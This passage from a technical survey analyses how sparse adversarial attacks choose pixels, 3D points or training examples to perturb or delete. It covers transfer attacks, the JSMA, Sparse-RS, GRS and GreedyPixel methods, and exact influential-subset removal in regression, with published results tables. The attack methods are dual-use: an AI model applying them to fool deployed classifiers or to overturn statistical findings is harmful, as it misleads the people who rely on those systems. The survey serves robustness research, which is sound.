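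On the source, the penalty can have the opposite effect. The 2020 study attacked an ensemble of three networks that included ResNet-152. Adding the penalty lowered the success rate on ResNet-152 from 99.9% to 94.1%. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) found the same trade-off when they independently re-tested the attack with 5,000 images and 18 target models. These are their results, in percent, with ResNet-50 as the source. LinBP is an attack that skips the network's nonlinear steps when computing gradients, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

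| Tested on | PGD | Interaction penalty | SGM | LinBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (source) | 100 | 92.8 | 99.98 | 100 |
| VGG-16 | 40.9 | 66.3 | 85.4 | 91.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 49.0 | 77.2 | 84.6 | 92.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 12.2 | 34.4 | 42.5 | 55.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 | 9.5 |

With the penalty, attacks transfer better than PGD to every target, which supports the link between interactions and transfer. But SGM and LinBP transfer better still without measuring interactions, though even they rarely fool the vision transformer. Reducing interactions is therefore unlikely to be the main reason these attacks transfer, unless the average over grid cells misses most of the interactions that affect transfer.

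### A common explanation for twelve attacks

Zhang and colleagues argue that twelve attacks designed to transfer between models, including SGM, VR and LinBP, all work by reducing interactions. They explain the link between interactions and transfer through the categories a model ranks just below the correct one. If the source model ranks "dog" second for an image of a cat, the attack may mainly raise the score for "dog", which helps little against a target model that ranks "horse" second. When the source model scores the wrong categories more evenly, the attack mainly lowers the score for "cat", and the interactions are also smaller.

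The argument relies on strong simplifications. The proofs use a second-order approximation and ignore the operations that limit each pixel's change, and two of the proofs cover only two-category classifiers. For several attacks, Zhang and colleagues argue by rough analogy with another method. They list 15 attacks but derive the result for only 12. One of the other three, which randomly resizes and pads the image, transferred best to most targets when Yu and colleagues used a vision transformer as the source.

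The proofs and the experiments also concern different interactions. The proofs use the cross-entropy loss, whose scale creates synergy even when effects on the margin are additive, and they assume that the perturbation hardly changes which of the network's units are active. The experiments measured the margin. If the same units stayed active in a piecewise-linear network, every logit would change additively, and the margin could show interactions only if a different wrong category came to have the highest logit. The measured interactions must therefore come largely from effects that the proofs leave out.

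The 2022 paper's proofs for multi-step attacks also include each unit's interaction with itself, δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ, in the total. This term is the curvature of a single unit's effect, so an attack can reduce the total without reducing any interaction between different units.

### What transfer means for attack cost

An attacker who can't compute gradients on the target may build the attack on another model. If the attack relies on synergy, the changed points may have much less effect on the target, and the attacker will then need to change more points or move them farther. In the earlier max-pooling example, deleting P and Q works because they supply the two highest values in one of PointNet's channels. The same deletions might do almost nothing in a network with different channels. The small number of points needed to fool one classifier is therefore a poor estimate of the number needed to fool another.

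Attacks on 3D shapes often transfer poorly between networks. In *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025), the attack from *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* fooled PointNet every time, but the same altered shapes fooled PointNet++, DGCNN and PointConv only 1.0% to 1.3% of the time. *Topo-ADV* (2026) reports transfer rates from DGCNN to PointNet of 4.4% to 21.3% for six attacks. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) attributes poor transfer to overfitting to the source network's gradients. Transfer could fail because the moved points lose their synergy on another network, or because their individual effects differ there, and transfer rates alone can't distinguish these causes.

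### Regions of 3D shapes

*Interpreting Representation Quality of DNNs for 3D Point Cloud Processing* (Shen, Ren and colleagues, 2021) measured interactions in PointNet, PointNet++, PointConv, DGCNN and GCNN, a version of DGCNN with fixed links between points. Shen, Ren and colleagues divided each shape of 1,024 points into 32 regions. They removed a region by moving its points to the centre, as Zheng and colleagues did. They used log(p/(1 − p)) as the score, where p is the probability of the correct category, and estimated Shapley values by sampling.

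Very low-order interactions dominated in all five networks. Shen and colleagues concluded that the networks rely mainly on small, local structures and learn few that span the whole object. For PointNet, max pooling is a simpler explanation. Two regions are redundant in a channel to the extent that both exceed the highest value among the other regions present. As more regions appear, that highest value rises, so the redundancy shrinks.

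The result's meaning for an attacker depends on the baseline, the input from which the game starts. Shen and colleagues start with an empty shape and add regions, so low orders describe shapes that are mostly missing. An attacker who deletes two regions from an intact shape is working at the highest order, where the other 30 regions are present, and deleting regions instead of adding them reverses the sign. The redundancy of −3.9 between P and Q when the analyst adds them becomes a synergy of +3.9 when the attacker deletes them. Wang and colleagues start from the unaltered image, so in their game low orders describe sparse attacks.

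Weak high-order interactions might therefore suggest that deleting regions from an intact shape has nearly additive effects. However, Shen and colleagues averaged the interactions over all pairs in a shape before taking the absolute value, so strong synergy and strong redundancy could have cancelled out.

They also trained a GCNN on rotations and translations chosen to fool it. This training kept the very low-order interactions and added very high-order ones, and accuracy on ModelNet10, a smaller set of objects, fell from 95.1% to 91.0%. If stronger high-order interactions mean that deletions combine less additively, per-point scores may be less reliable for the retrained network. But this training moved whole objects, and training against attacks on a few points could have a different effect.

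Later results don't all match this pattern. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) and *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) report that networks learn both low- and high-order interactions but few in between. The 2025 paper attributes the gap to middle-order interactions varying most across contexts. Interactions that are positive in some contexts and negative in others also average to a small number, so the measure itself may account for part of the gap. Ren and colleagues found that attacks on images mainly change high-order interactions. They replace missing pixels with average values, so high-order interactions are measured on a nearly complete image.

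### Measuring single points

Using grids or regions keeps the number of units manageable but, as with the large parts in SubAttack, doesn't show how individual points interact. Tang and colleagues reported counts for pairs of individual points for SCP, but these don't measure how each pair behaves once the other points in the set have moved.

A sparse attack makes point-level measurement much easier because only the moved points need to be units. With 36 moved points, finding each point's total interaction with the others takes 74 forward passes: one for the original shape, one for the finished attack, 36 with only one point moved, and 36 with only one point returned to its original position. Sun and colleagues already measured each point's contribution by returning points one at a time. Subtracting the effect of moving that point alone from its contribution would give its total interaction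 with the others. In the four-point example, the totals are −3 for A and B and +4 for C and D.

Repeating the 74 passes on a second classifier would help explain a failed transfer. Lost synergy would explain the failure if the single effects were similar on both classifiers but the positive interactions disappeared on the second.

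## Changing a few pixels when effects nearly add up

Experiments on images suggest that errors in the scores of individual pixels are often a larger problem than interactions between pixels. Even where the effects of different pixels nearly add up, a gradient poorly predicts the effect of changing a pixel to the extreme colours that sparse attacks use.

### Pairs of pixels in an early attack

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. The attack uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel, to score pixels for a target category the attacker chooses. For pixel i, let αᵢ be the derivative of the target's output and βᵢ the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs. Brightening a useful pixel should raise the target's output and lower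 the sum of the others, so the pixel's score is −αᵢβᵢ if αᵢ is positive and βᵢ is negative, and zero otherwise.

Very few pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pairs instead. It adds the two α values and the two β values, applies the same conditions to the sums, and multiplies. Papernot and colleagues give this example:

| | α | β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
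| Second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Both | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

The two pixels score zero separately and 26.55 together because of the score's two conditions. This resembles masking, but the calculation only adds first derivatives, so it contains no interaction. A linear network, in which effects on the outputs are exactly additive, would give the same 26.55. With α − β as the score, the pixels would get 4.9 and 5.5 separately and 10.4 together. Detecting a real interaction would require computing a second derivative or running the classifier with both pixels changed.

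After choosing a pair, the attack sets both pixels to full brightness, removes them from the search and recomputes the derivatives. This is greedy re-scoring, two pixels at a time. It never restores a pixel or checks whether a change helped. On handwritten digits of 784 pixels, it reached the chosen category in 97% of attempts, and the successful attacks changed about 32 pixels on average. Each step compares up to 306,936 pairs, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that this takes a lot of computation.

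### Testing whole sets on the classifier

Later attacks ran the classifier on many candidate sets. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) measures the effect of every single-pixel change directly, trying eight extreme colours per pixel. Its attack, CornerSearch, ranks these changes, draws random sets from the top of the ranking, favouring the highest-ranked changes, and tests each set. Croce and Hein rejected greedy re-scoring because it took too much computation and because a poor early choice would affect every later one. CornerSearch measures single effects without score error, and a random set can happen to include changes with synergy, but a masked pixel ranks too low to be drawn.

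*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) does not use scores. It starts by changing k random pixels to random extreme colours. At each step it restores some of them, changes the same number of new ones, and runs the classifier. It keeps the new set only if the loss falls. The number of pixels swapped per step shrinks during the search, from seven or eight to one when k is 50.

They compared the attacks on two ImageNet classifiers, changing 50 of the 50,176 pixels in each image. The table shows the percentage of images misclassified under attack, including the roughly 24% (VGG) and 22% (ResNet) that the classifiers get wrong without an attack.

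| Attack | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel saliency, exact gradients | 42.6 | 39.6 |
| Single-pixel saliency, estimated gradients | 49.6 | 44.8 |
| CornerSearch | 82.0 | 72.0 |
| Sparse-RS | 98.2 | 95.8 |

The saliency attack here is a simplified version that changes the pixel with the largest gradient at each step. It did better with estimated gradients than with exact ones. The version with estimates tested a new top-50 set after every ten forward passes, up to about 1,000 sets per image, so the extra attempts probably more than made up for the less accurate scores.

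Sparse-RS could use 10,000 forward passes per image, whereas 50 steps with exact gradients take the equivalent of 150. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because Sparse-RS needed a median of 88 passes on VGG and 150 on ResNet. CornerSearch used about 600,000, so Croce and colleagues tested it on only 100 images instead of 500. They also tried a stronger gradient attack, PGD₀, which optimises the changes and repeatedly cuts them back to 50 pixels. It reached 87.0% and 81.2%.

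### Why a gradient misjudges a full pixel change

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* examines why gradients do so poorly here, starting from the λC/2 bound mentioned earlier. To see where the bound comes from, suppose one pixel's colour changes by v, and imagine making the change gradually. The total change in the margin Δm is the average slope along the way, but the gradient g gives only the slope at the start. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of colour change, then after a fraction t of the move the slope can differ from its starting value by at most λt‖v‖². The average of t is one half, so

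|Δm − g·v| ≤ λ‖v‖²/2 ≤ λC/2.

The last step holds because each of the C colour channels can change by at most 1. For a colour image, the error can therefore reach 1.5λ. A pixel is certain to help only if its predicted effect exceeds this amount. The order of two pixels is certain only if their predictions differ by more than the sum of their error limits.

An attack is much easier when it changes each channel by at most 4/255. The predicted effect shrinks in proportion to the change, but the error limit shrinks with the square of the change, so relative to the prediction, the limit is about 64 times smaller than for a full-range change.

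The bound applies only to the effect of changing one pixel with the others fixed, so it limits score error but doesn't cover interactions between pixels. It also can't show how large the error is in practice, because the study doesn't estimate λ and networks with ReLU units have corners where the gradient jumps.

### Comparing predictions with measured effects

The study therefore measured the errors during actual searches. It used 12 classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten categories, and five for ImageNet. It paused the searches before steps 100 and 1,000, on images that were not yet misclassified. At each pause, it ran the classifier on every image that could be made from the current one by changing one more pixel to the colour the gradient recommended, or by restoring one changed pixel. It also tested a sample of swaps, which change one more pixel and restore another.

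These are the correlations before step 1,000. The drop column compares rankings, and the other two compare the values themselves. The nine robust CIFAR-10 models come from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers trained to resist attacks.

| Classifiers | Add: predicted and true | Drop: predicted and true | Swap: sum and true |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nine robust models | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
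| CIFAR-10, standard | −0.09 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, two trained against sparse attacks | −0.29 and −0.13 | −0.15 and −0.14 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet, standard | −0.21 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet, four robust models | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.63 to 0.65 | 1.00 |

On several models, the gradient's predictions for added pixels were in the wrong direction. The sums of measured effects were accurate on every model, so in these measurements the error in the scores was much larger than the error from assuming that effects add.

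The gradient was least reliable for the pixels that top-k selection picks, because the pixels with the largest gradients also had the least linear effects. On one robust ImageNet model, based on the gradient, changing one of the 0.1% of pixels with the highest scores should have lowered the margin by 0.074 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.020. On a robust CIFAR-10 model, the predicted fall was 0.461 and the actual fall was 0.072.

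The measurements come from difficult cases, since they exclude images that the search had already caused the model to misclassify. The gradient may be more useful early in an attack. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 models, gradient-based swaps improved the set 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as random ones before step 100, but only 2.1 to 4.6 times as often before step 1,000.

### Accepting only changes that work

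The same study uses these results to design an attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). Like Sparse-RS, it swaps pixels and keeps a swap only if the true loss improves, but it uses the gradient to guide which swaps it tries. GRS draws new pixels at random, favouring those with high scores, and sets their colours from the sign of the gradient. It follows the ranking more closely when choosing which pixels to restore, because the predictions for restoring pixels are often better. It doesn't try the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap.

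An ablation tests the acceptance rule by letting GRS accept every swap. Both versions stop as soon as they find a successful set, so they differ only in which set they continue from. The table gives the percentage of images that each of six classifiers, out of the ten tested, still got right. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The table also includes Sparse-RS and GreedyPixel, an attack described below.

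| Classifier | Pixels | GRS | GRS, accepting every swap | Sparse-RS | GreedyPixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5 | 6.0 | 17.5 | 6.8 | 61.1 |
| CIFAR-10, robust ResNet-18 | 20 | 4.6 | 26.1 | 7.2 | 49.3 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse attacks | 20 | 58.0 | 87.2 | 61.4 | 83.3 |
| ImageNet, standard | 50 | 3.3 | 27.3 | 5.3 | 42.2 |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-18 | 50 | 4.0 | 13.1 | 6.5 | 19.0 |
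| ImageNet, robust XCiT | 50 | 26.4 | 43.7 | 40.3 | 58.6 |

Across all ten classifiers, accepting every swap left between 9.1 and 29.2 percentage points more images correctly classified. No other design choice mattered nearly as much. In an earlier version of GRS, choosing pixels at random instead of by gradient weakened the attack by only 0.5 to 1.3 points on CIFAR-10. On two ImageNet models used for tuning, following the gradient too closely when adding pixels left 13.0% and 11.0% of images correctly classified, compared with 7.4% and 7.8% for a looser rule.

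Accepting a swap only if it improves the true loss helps against score error, because a bad prediction wastes one test instead of putting a bad pixel in the set. A calculation in the study shows how much this can matter even when effects are perfectly additive and the gradient is useless. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, and the attack succeeds once its set of 20 contains 10 of them. Drawing a new random set each time would take around 70 million attempts, while swapping one random pixel at a time and keeping every improvement would take about 300.

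The test also helps against additivity error because it runs the classifier on the complete set, so the result includes every interaction within that set. In the earlier four-point example, greedy re-scoring with two changes ends with A and C, for an effect of 4. A search that accepts improving swaps can then replace A with D to reach the best pair, C and D, for an effect of 6.

But the search can miss a better set if it never tries it. In the max-pooling example, deleting U and V lowers the maxima by a total of 2, while deleting P and Q lowers them by 4. Starting from U and V, any single swap reduces the total to 1.1 or less, so the search rejects it. Replacing both points at once could reach P and Q, but in a shape of 1,024 points, a random double swap has only about a 1 in 520,000 chance of picking them.

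The acceptance rule can also change the conclusion of a robustness test. Sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD), a standard attack, accepts every step. On a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist sPGD, the better of sPGD's two versions left 75.0% of images correctly classified with 20 changed pixels, while Sparse-RS left 35.2%. A test that used only sPGD would have made the model look more than twice as robust.

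### GreedyPixel's fixed order

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to order the pixels and the true loss to set their colours. It ranks all the pixels once, by the size of their gradients on the original image, and works down the list. The gradients may come from the attacked classifier or from a substitute. For each pixel, it tests eight combinations of the largest allowed increases and decreases in red, green and blue. It keeps the best combination if that lowers the margin and otherwise leaves the pixel unchanged.

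For the comparison in the table, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* cut GreedyPixel's list to the first k pixels, which makes it top-k selection followed by a careful choice of colours. This version left 48% to 69% of images correctly classified on the nine robust CIFAR-10 models, compared with 3% to 12% for GRS, so testing the colours evidently didn't make up for a poor choice of pixels.

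The original attack has no such limit and can go further down the list when the first pixels don't help. With unrestricted colours, it succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image after an average of 318 forward passes, enough to try about 40 pixels. That is a success for an attacker who pays for queries, but 40 would be a poor estimate of the smallest number of pixels that can fool the classifier.

GreedyPixel's ranking is more useful when each pixel changes only slightly, as the bound suggests. With changes of up to 4/255 and at most 20,000 forward passes, GreedyPixel fooled an ImageNet classifier on 86.1% of images when it ranked pixels using that classifier's own gradients, on 57.6% to 60.0% when it used gradients from other networks, and on 54.9% when it used a random order.

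The GreedyPixel experiments also tested whether updating the pixel order helps. With small changes and exact gradients on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with one fixed order and 97.4% of the time when it recomputed the order every 100 pixels and started again from the top. Restarting also keeps the attack from reaching pixels further down the list, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recomputing. A fairer comparison is with an attack that cycled through the top 10% of the original list, about 102 pixels, and succeeded only 50.3% of the time. Recomputing therefore appears to help a lot, although it also lets new pixels into the set.

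Wang and colleagues state that after one pass through all the pixels, no change to a single pixel can lower the loss further. That is guaranteed only if effects are additive. If pixels interact, a later change can alter the best colour for an earlier pixel, and correcting that pixel would take another pass.

### Interactions that a single swap can miss

The near-perfect correlations for swaps are the best evidence here for additive effects, but they cover a narrow case. Let j be the changed pixel that the swap restores, i the pixel it adds, and T the other changed pixels. Measuring effects as falls in the margin, and using the Δᵢⱼ defined for the Shapley interaction index, gives

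(add + drop) − swap = Δᵢⱼ(T).

The comparison therefore measures a real interaction, but only between a pixel in the set and one outside it, not between two pixels outside it. In the four-point example, suppose only A has changed. Adding C raises the effect by 1, dropping A lowers it by 3, and swapping A for C changes it by −2, the sum of the two. The same is true for D. Every swap involving C or D therefore looks additive, although adding both would reveal a synergy of 4. A swap can reveal that synergy only after C or D has entered the set.

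The correlation can also be high when the interaction is as large as the effect of the added pixel. Suppose the effects of drops have a standard deviation of 1, while the effects of adds and the interactions each have a standard deviation of 0.2, all independent. The sum of the drop and add effects would still have a correlation of 0.98 with the effect of the swap. The experiments may have had a similar imbalance between drops and adds. On one robust CIFAR-10 model, dropping a random changed pixel raised the margin by 0.27 on average, while adding one of the top-ranked pixels lowered it by only 0.07. Comparing the size of the average interaction with that of the average add effect would be more informative than the correlation.

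Small interactions can also accumulate. Suppose changing any one of 20 pixels alone lowers the margin by 0.1, so the predicted effect of changing all 20 is 2. An interaction of −0.005 for each pair would barely be noticeable in a single swap, but 20 pixels form 190 pairs, and together they would reduce the effect by 0.95, almost half the prediction.

One result suggests that single-pixel measurements miss something. On the two models trained against sparse attacks, the gradient did no better than random choice on any of these measurements. Yet on one of those models, GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points, and removing the gradient from GRS made it weaker. GRS swaps many pixels at once early in the search, so interactions among them might explain this, but the study does not settle the question.

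A more direct test would measure the effect of changing each pixel alone in the original image, change the k pixels with the largest effects all at once, and compare the result with the best set that GRS finds. If the two sets worked equally well, accurate single effects would be enough to choose the pixels. If the GRS set worked much better, interactions would matter for that choice even though individual swaps look additive.

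## Removing training points from a linear regression

In linear regression, a formula gives the exact effect of removing any set of training examples, so researchers can calculate interactions instead of measuring or approximating them, as they must for pixels and 3D points. A linear regression predicts a number, such as the strength of a concrete mix, by multiplying each feature of an example by a coefficient and adding up the results. Ordinary least squares finds the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors.

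The points are now training examples, and the adversary can only delete them. The adversary may want to raise one prediction or reverse the sign of a coefficient. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is named after the search for the k examples whose removal has the largest effect. Statisticians run the same search to check whether a study's conclusion depends on a few records.

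### Leverage and cross-leverage

Let xᵢ be the features of example i, yᵢ its true value, and N the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over all training examples. Apart from a constant factor, N is the Hessian of the squared error. The leverage of example i and its cross-leverage with example j are

hᵢ = xᵢᵀN⁻¹xᵢ and hᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀN⁻¹xⱼ.

If yᵢ rises by 1, the prediction for example i rises by its leverage, hᵢ, and the prediction for example j changes by the cross-leverage, hᵢⱼ. When hᵢ is close to 1, the fitted line passes almost exactly through example i, whatever the value of yᵢ. Examples with unusual features have high leverage, and two examples with similar unusual features also have high cross-leverage. The leverages add up to the number of coefficients, so most leverages are tiny in a large data set with few coefficients.

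Let rᵢ be the error on example i, meaning the prediction minus the true value. A high-leverage example pulls the line towards itself, which makes its error look small. After someone removes it and refits the model, the error becomes rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). If uᵢ is the amount by which the prediction for a chosen test input rises when yᵢ rises by 1, removing example i changes that prediction by

aᵢ = uᵢrᵢ / (1 − hᵢ).

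The influence function leaves out the division and gives uᵢrᵢ. *Rescaled Influence Functions* applied the same correction to logistic regression.

### The removal formula

For a set S, let M be the matrix with the leverages of its examples on the diagonal and their cross-leverages elsewhere. The formula of Hu and colleagues for the exact change in the prediction is then

F(S) = uᵀ(I − M)⁻¹r,

where u and r list the values for the examples in S, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − M)⁻¹r lists the errors that the refitted model makes on the removed examples. The effect is therefore the sum of each uᵢ times the new error on example i, and examples interact because removing one changes the error on another.

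Simpler methods replace the inverse matrix with an approximation:

| Used in place of (I − M)⁻¹ | Result |
|---|---|
| I | Sum of influence function scores |
| 1/(1 − hᵢ) on the diagonal, zero elsewhere | Sum of exact single effects |
| I + M | Second-order approximation |

Ignoring the leverages causes score error, and ignoring the cross-leverages causes additivity error. "Second-order influence estimates for groups of training examples" covers the second-order approximation for classifiers.

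For two examples, the formula becomes

F({i, j}) = [(1 − hᵢ)(1 − hⱼ)(aᵢ + aⱼ) + hᵢⱼ(uᵢrⱼ + uⱼrᵢ)] / [(1 − hᵢ)(1 − hⱼ) − hᵢⱼ²].

If the cross-leverage is zero, this equals aᵢ + aⱼ. Otherwise, the hᵢⱼ² in the denominator inflates the sum, while the second term of the numerator can add to or subtract from it. Hu and colleagues trace two kinds of failure, which they call amplification and cancellation, to these terms.

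### Amplification

Amplification is strongest for duplicates. If a data set contains several copies of an unusual example, removing one has little effect because the others hold the line in place. For c copies that each have leverage h, the joint effect is

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the single effect. An additive method would multiply the single effect by c.

| Leverage of each copy | Two copies | Three copies |
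|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.02 | 3.06 |
| 0.1 | 2.25 | 3.86 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 21 |

At a leverage of 0.01, adding the single effects is almost correct. At 0.3, the sum underestimates the effect of removing three copies by a factor of seven. The multiplier grows without limit as h approaches 1/c, where only the copies provide information about some combination of the coefficients, so removing them leaves it undetermined.

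In an illustration by Hu and colleagues, the two examples with the largest individual effects are neighbours with large errors, but removing a different pair, two neighbours with high leverage, has the largest joint effect. Top-k selection, which ranks examples by their individual effects, therefore picks the wrong pair even when those effects are exact.

### Cancellation

Cancellation, an extreme form of redundancy, occurs when removing a set has less effect than removing only part of it. Suppose two examples each have a leverage of 0.4, their cross-leverage is −0.3, both have u = 1, and their errors are 3 and 1. Removing only the first raises the prediction by 3/0.6 = 5, and removing only the second raises it by 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. These effects sum to 6.67, but removing both examples raises the prediction by only 4.44, less than removing the first alone.

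The second example's error explains why. The model at first predicts a value for it that is too high by 1. Removing the first example changes this error to −0.5, so the line now passes below the second example. Removing the second example as well moves the prediction back down.

Hu and colleagues prove that ranking by exact single effects finds the best set when every cross-leverage is zero. In their setting, where all but two examples fit a linear rule perfectly, one nonzero cross-leverage makes the ranking fail for some labels and test inputs. They chose the test input to make the proof work, so the theorem shows that failure is possible but not how common it is.

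Influence scores also can't rank the points for some targets. If the target is the training loss or the distance the coefficients move, its gradient is zero at the fitted model, so every score is zero.

### Adaptive greedy selection

Hu and colleagues call greedy re-scoring "adaptive greedy selection" when the model is refit after each removal. In the cancellation example, this method would remove the first example and then compute a negative effect for removing the second. They prove that under cancellation, in the same setting, the method finds the best pair if that pair contains the example with the largest single effect. Amplification can make the best pair exclude that example, and the method then misses the pair, as greedy re-scoring did in the earlier four-point example.

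The experiment compared adaptive selection with ranking the training examples once. For each of 50 test inputs, both methods chose examples whose removal should raise the prediction or, for classifiers, the log-odds of the correct class. An attacker who wanted to lower the log-odds would reverse the sign of every score.

| Task | Model | Training examples | Largest k | Time for the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
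| Concrete strength | Linear regression | 980 | 100 | Under 20 seconds |
| Two types of waveform | Logistic regression | 3,204 | 100 | 2 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | Small neural network | 5,000 | 50 | 28 hours |

Adaptive selection had a larger average effect in all three tasks at every k, and it had the larger effect on more of the test inputs. In the linear regression, both methods used exact single effects, so the improvement must come from interactions between points. For the two classifiers, both methods used influence functions, and refitting may have improved the scores as well as accounting for earlier removals.

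Training the same neural network twice produces different models, so Hu and colleagues averaged the results of five networks. To save time, they removed five examples per step and continued training from the previous networks instead of starting again. Adaptive selection kept its advantage across random seeds, although the share of test inputs on which it did better varied.

None of these experiments compares adaptive selection with the best possible set. The usual guarantee for greedy methods doesn't apply because it requires submodularity, and Hu and colleagues show that even the second-order approximation is generally not submodular. *When Weak Submodularity Meets Matroids* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a weaker guarantee, under which greedy selection achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible effect, where γ measures how much of a joint gain the separate gains account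 for. With γ = 0.5, that is 39%. But this guarantee also requires that adding a point never lowers the effect, which is false when points cancel each other's effects.

### An exact search for one coefficient

Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, show that an adversary who wants to change a single coefficient can find the best set without a greedy search. They first adjust the outcome and the feature of interest for all the other features, leaving one adjusted feature x̃ᵢ and one error r̃ᵢ per example. Here the error is the true value minus the prediction. Each example then has a weight wᵢ = x̃ᵢr̃ᵢ and a curvature cᵢ = x̃ᵢ². If T is the total curvature, removing a set S lowers the coefficient by exactly

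W(S) / G(S), where W(S) = Σwᵢ and G(S) = T − Σcᵢ,

with both sums over the examples in S. W and G are each additive, but their ratio is not. Removing an example with high curvature shrinks the denominator, which magnifies the contributions of all the other removed examples.

Consider five examples with a total curvature of 12:

| Example | w | c | Effect alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1 | 0.27 |
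| B | 2.8 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 1.8 | 4 | 0.23 |
| D | 1.8 | 4 | 0.23 |
| E | −9.4 | 2 | −0.94 |

Suppose the adversary may remove two examples. Ranking by single effects selects A and B, for an effect of 5.8/10 = 0.58. Greedy re-scoring removes A first and then C, which adds 0.41 for a total of 4.8/7 = 0.69. The best pair is C and D, with an effect of 3.6/4 = 0.90. Because each has a leverage of 4/12, removing both copies has four times the effect of removing one, which is 0.225.

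Dinkelbach's method, published in 1967 for maximising ratios, finds this pair by repeated top-k selection. It starts with a guess η for the best effect and looks for a set with a higher ratio, meaning one for which W(S) − ηG(S) is positive. This expression equals

Σ(wᵢ + ηcᵢ) − ηT,

which is additive apart from a constant. Top-k selection with the scores wᵢ + ηcᵢ therefore maximises it. The method then sets η to the ratio of the chosen set and repeats until the set stops changing.

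| η | A | B | C | D | E | Chosen pair | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 | −9.40 | A, B | 0.58 |
| 0.58 | 3.58 | 3.38 | 4.12 | 4.12 | −8.24 | C, D | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 3.90 | 3.70 | 5.40 | 5.40 | −7.60 | C, D | 0.90 |

The last row proves that C and D are the optimal pair. Their scores sum to 10.8, which equals ηT. Every other pair has a lower sum and therefore an effect below 0.90.

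If the adversary may remove three examples, the best set is A, C and D, with an effect of 2.2. A is in the best sets of one and three, but not in the best set of two. Greedy selection never drops an example once chosen, so it misses the best pair but finds the best set of three. If the coefficient were 0.8, removing C and D would reverse its sign, while top-k selection and greedy re-scoring would both have to remove three examples.

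### Benchmarks and limits

Konrad and Kuschnig compared their algorithm with testing every set, on simulated data with up to 50 examples and up to three removals. The algorithm found the best set every time in more than 10,000 simulations of each type, while greedy selection sometimes didn't. It took less than 200 milliseconds to remove 100,000 examples from a million, while greedy selection took that long to remove 50 from 10,000. Across these speed tests, Dinkelbach's method needed a median of three rounds and never more than six.

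They also applied it to seven trials of microcredit, the lending of small sums to poor households. Removing one record reversed the sign of the estimated effect in two of the trials, and removing 15 was enough in all seven. Greedy selection often chose a different set of records from the best one but came close to the largest possible effect. The exception was the trial in Mongolia when the aim was to lower the estimate. There, the best set changed abruptly at one size, and greedy selection fell short of the largest possible effect from that size on.

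The guarantee covers only the regression on the adjusted values. Removing records from a complete regression would also change the adjustments for the other features, so the set with the best ratio may not be the best one after a full refit. Keeping the adjustments fixed makes the problem much easier. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) cites a proof that, under standard assumptions, any exact algorithm for the full problem takes exponential time in the number of features in the worst case. That proof covers a variant in which the adversary can also reduce a record's weight without removing it.

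The method also requires that the effect can be written as this kind of ratio. This generally isn't possible for logistic regression or neural networks, and it isn't possible for an attack on several coefficients at once. In these cases, an attacker would need an approximation.

### When approximations miss a fragile result

Huang and colleagues tested whether approximate methods detect when removing at most 1% of a data set would reverse the sign of a coefficient. A method fails if refitting the model without the examples it selected leaves the sign unchanged. They simulated the first three data sets in the table and took the others from real studies, thinning the housing and sparrow data so that a few records made up about 1% of the data.

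| Data | Removals that reverse the sign | Coefficient before and after | Influence scores | Exact single effects | Greedy with exact effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One distant outlier | 1 of 1,001 | 1 → −1 | Fails | Works | Works |
| Small distant group | 10 of 1,010 | 0.52 → −0.99 | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Main group with little spread | 10 of 1,010 | 7.40 → −1.04 | Fails | Fails | Works |
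| Gene activity in mice | 172 of 65,539 | 0.536 → −0.003 | Fails | Fails | Works |
| House prices and pool size | 3 of 340 | 208 → −7 | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Sparrow measurements | 1 of about 130 | −0.69 → 0.40 | Works | Works | Works |

For the single outlier, the only problem is that its own influence score is wrong, and joint effects play no part. The outlier lies so far from the other points that the fitted line passes almost exactly through it, so its residual and influence score are close to zero. Its leverage h is close to 1, and dividing the score by 1 − h corrects it.

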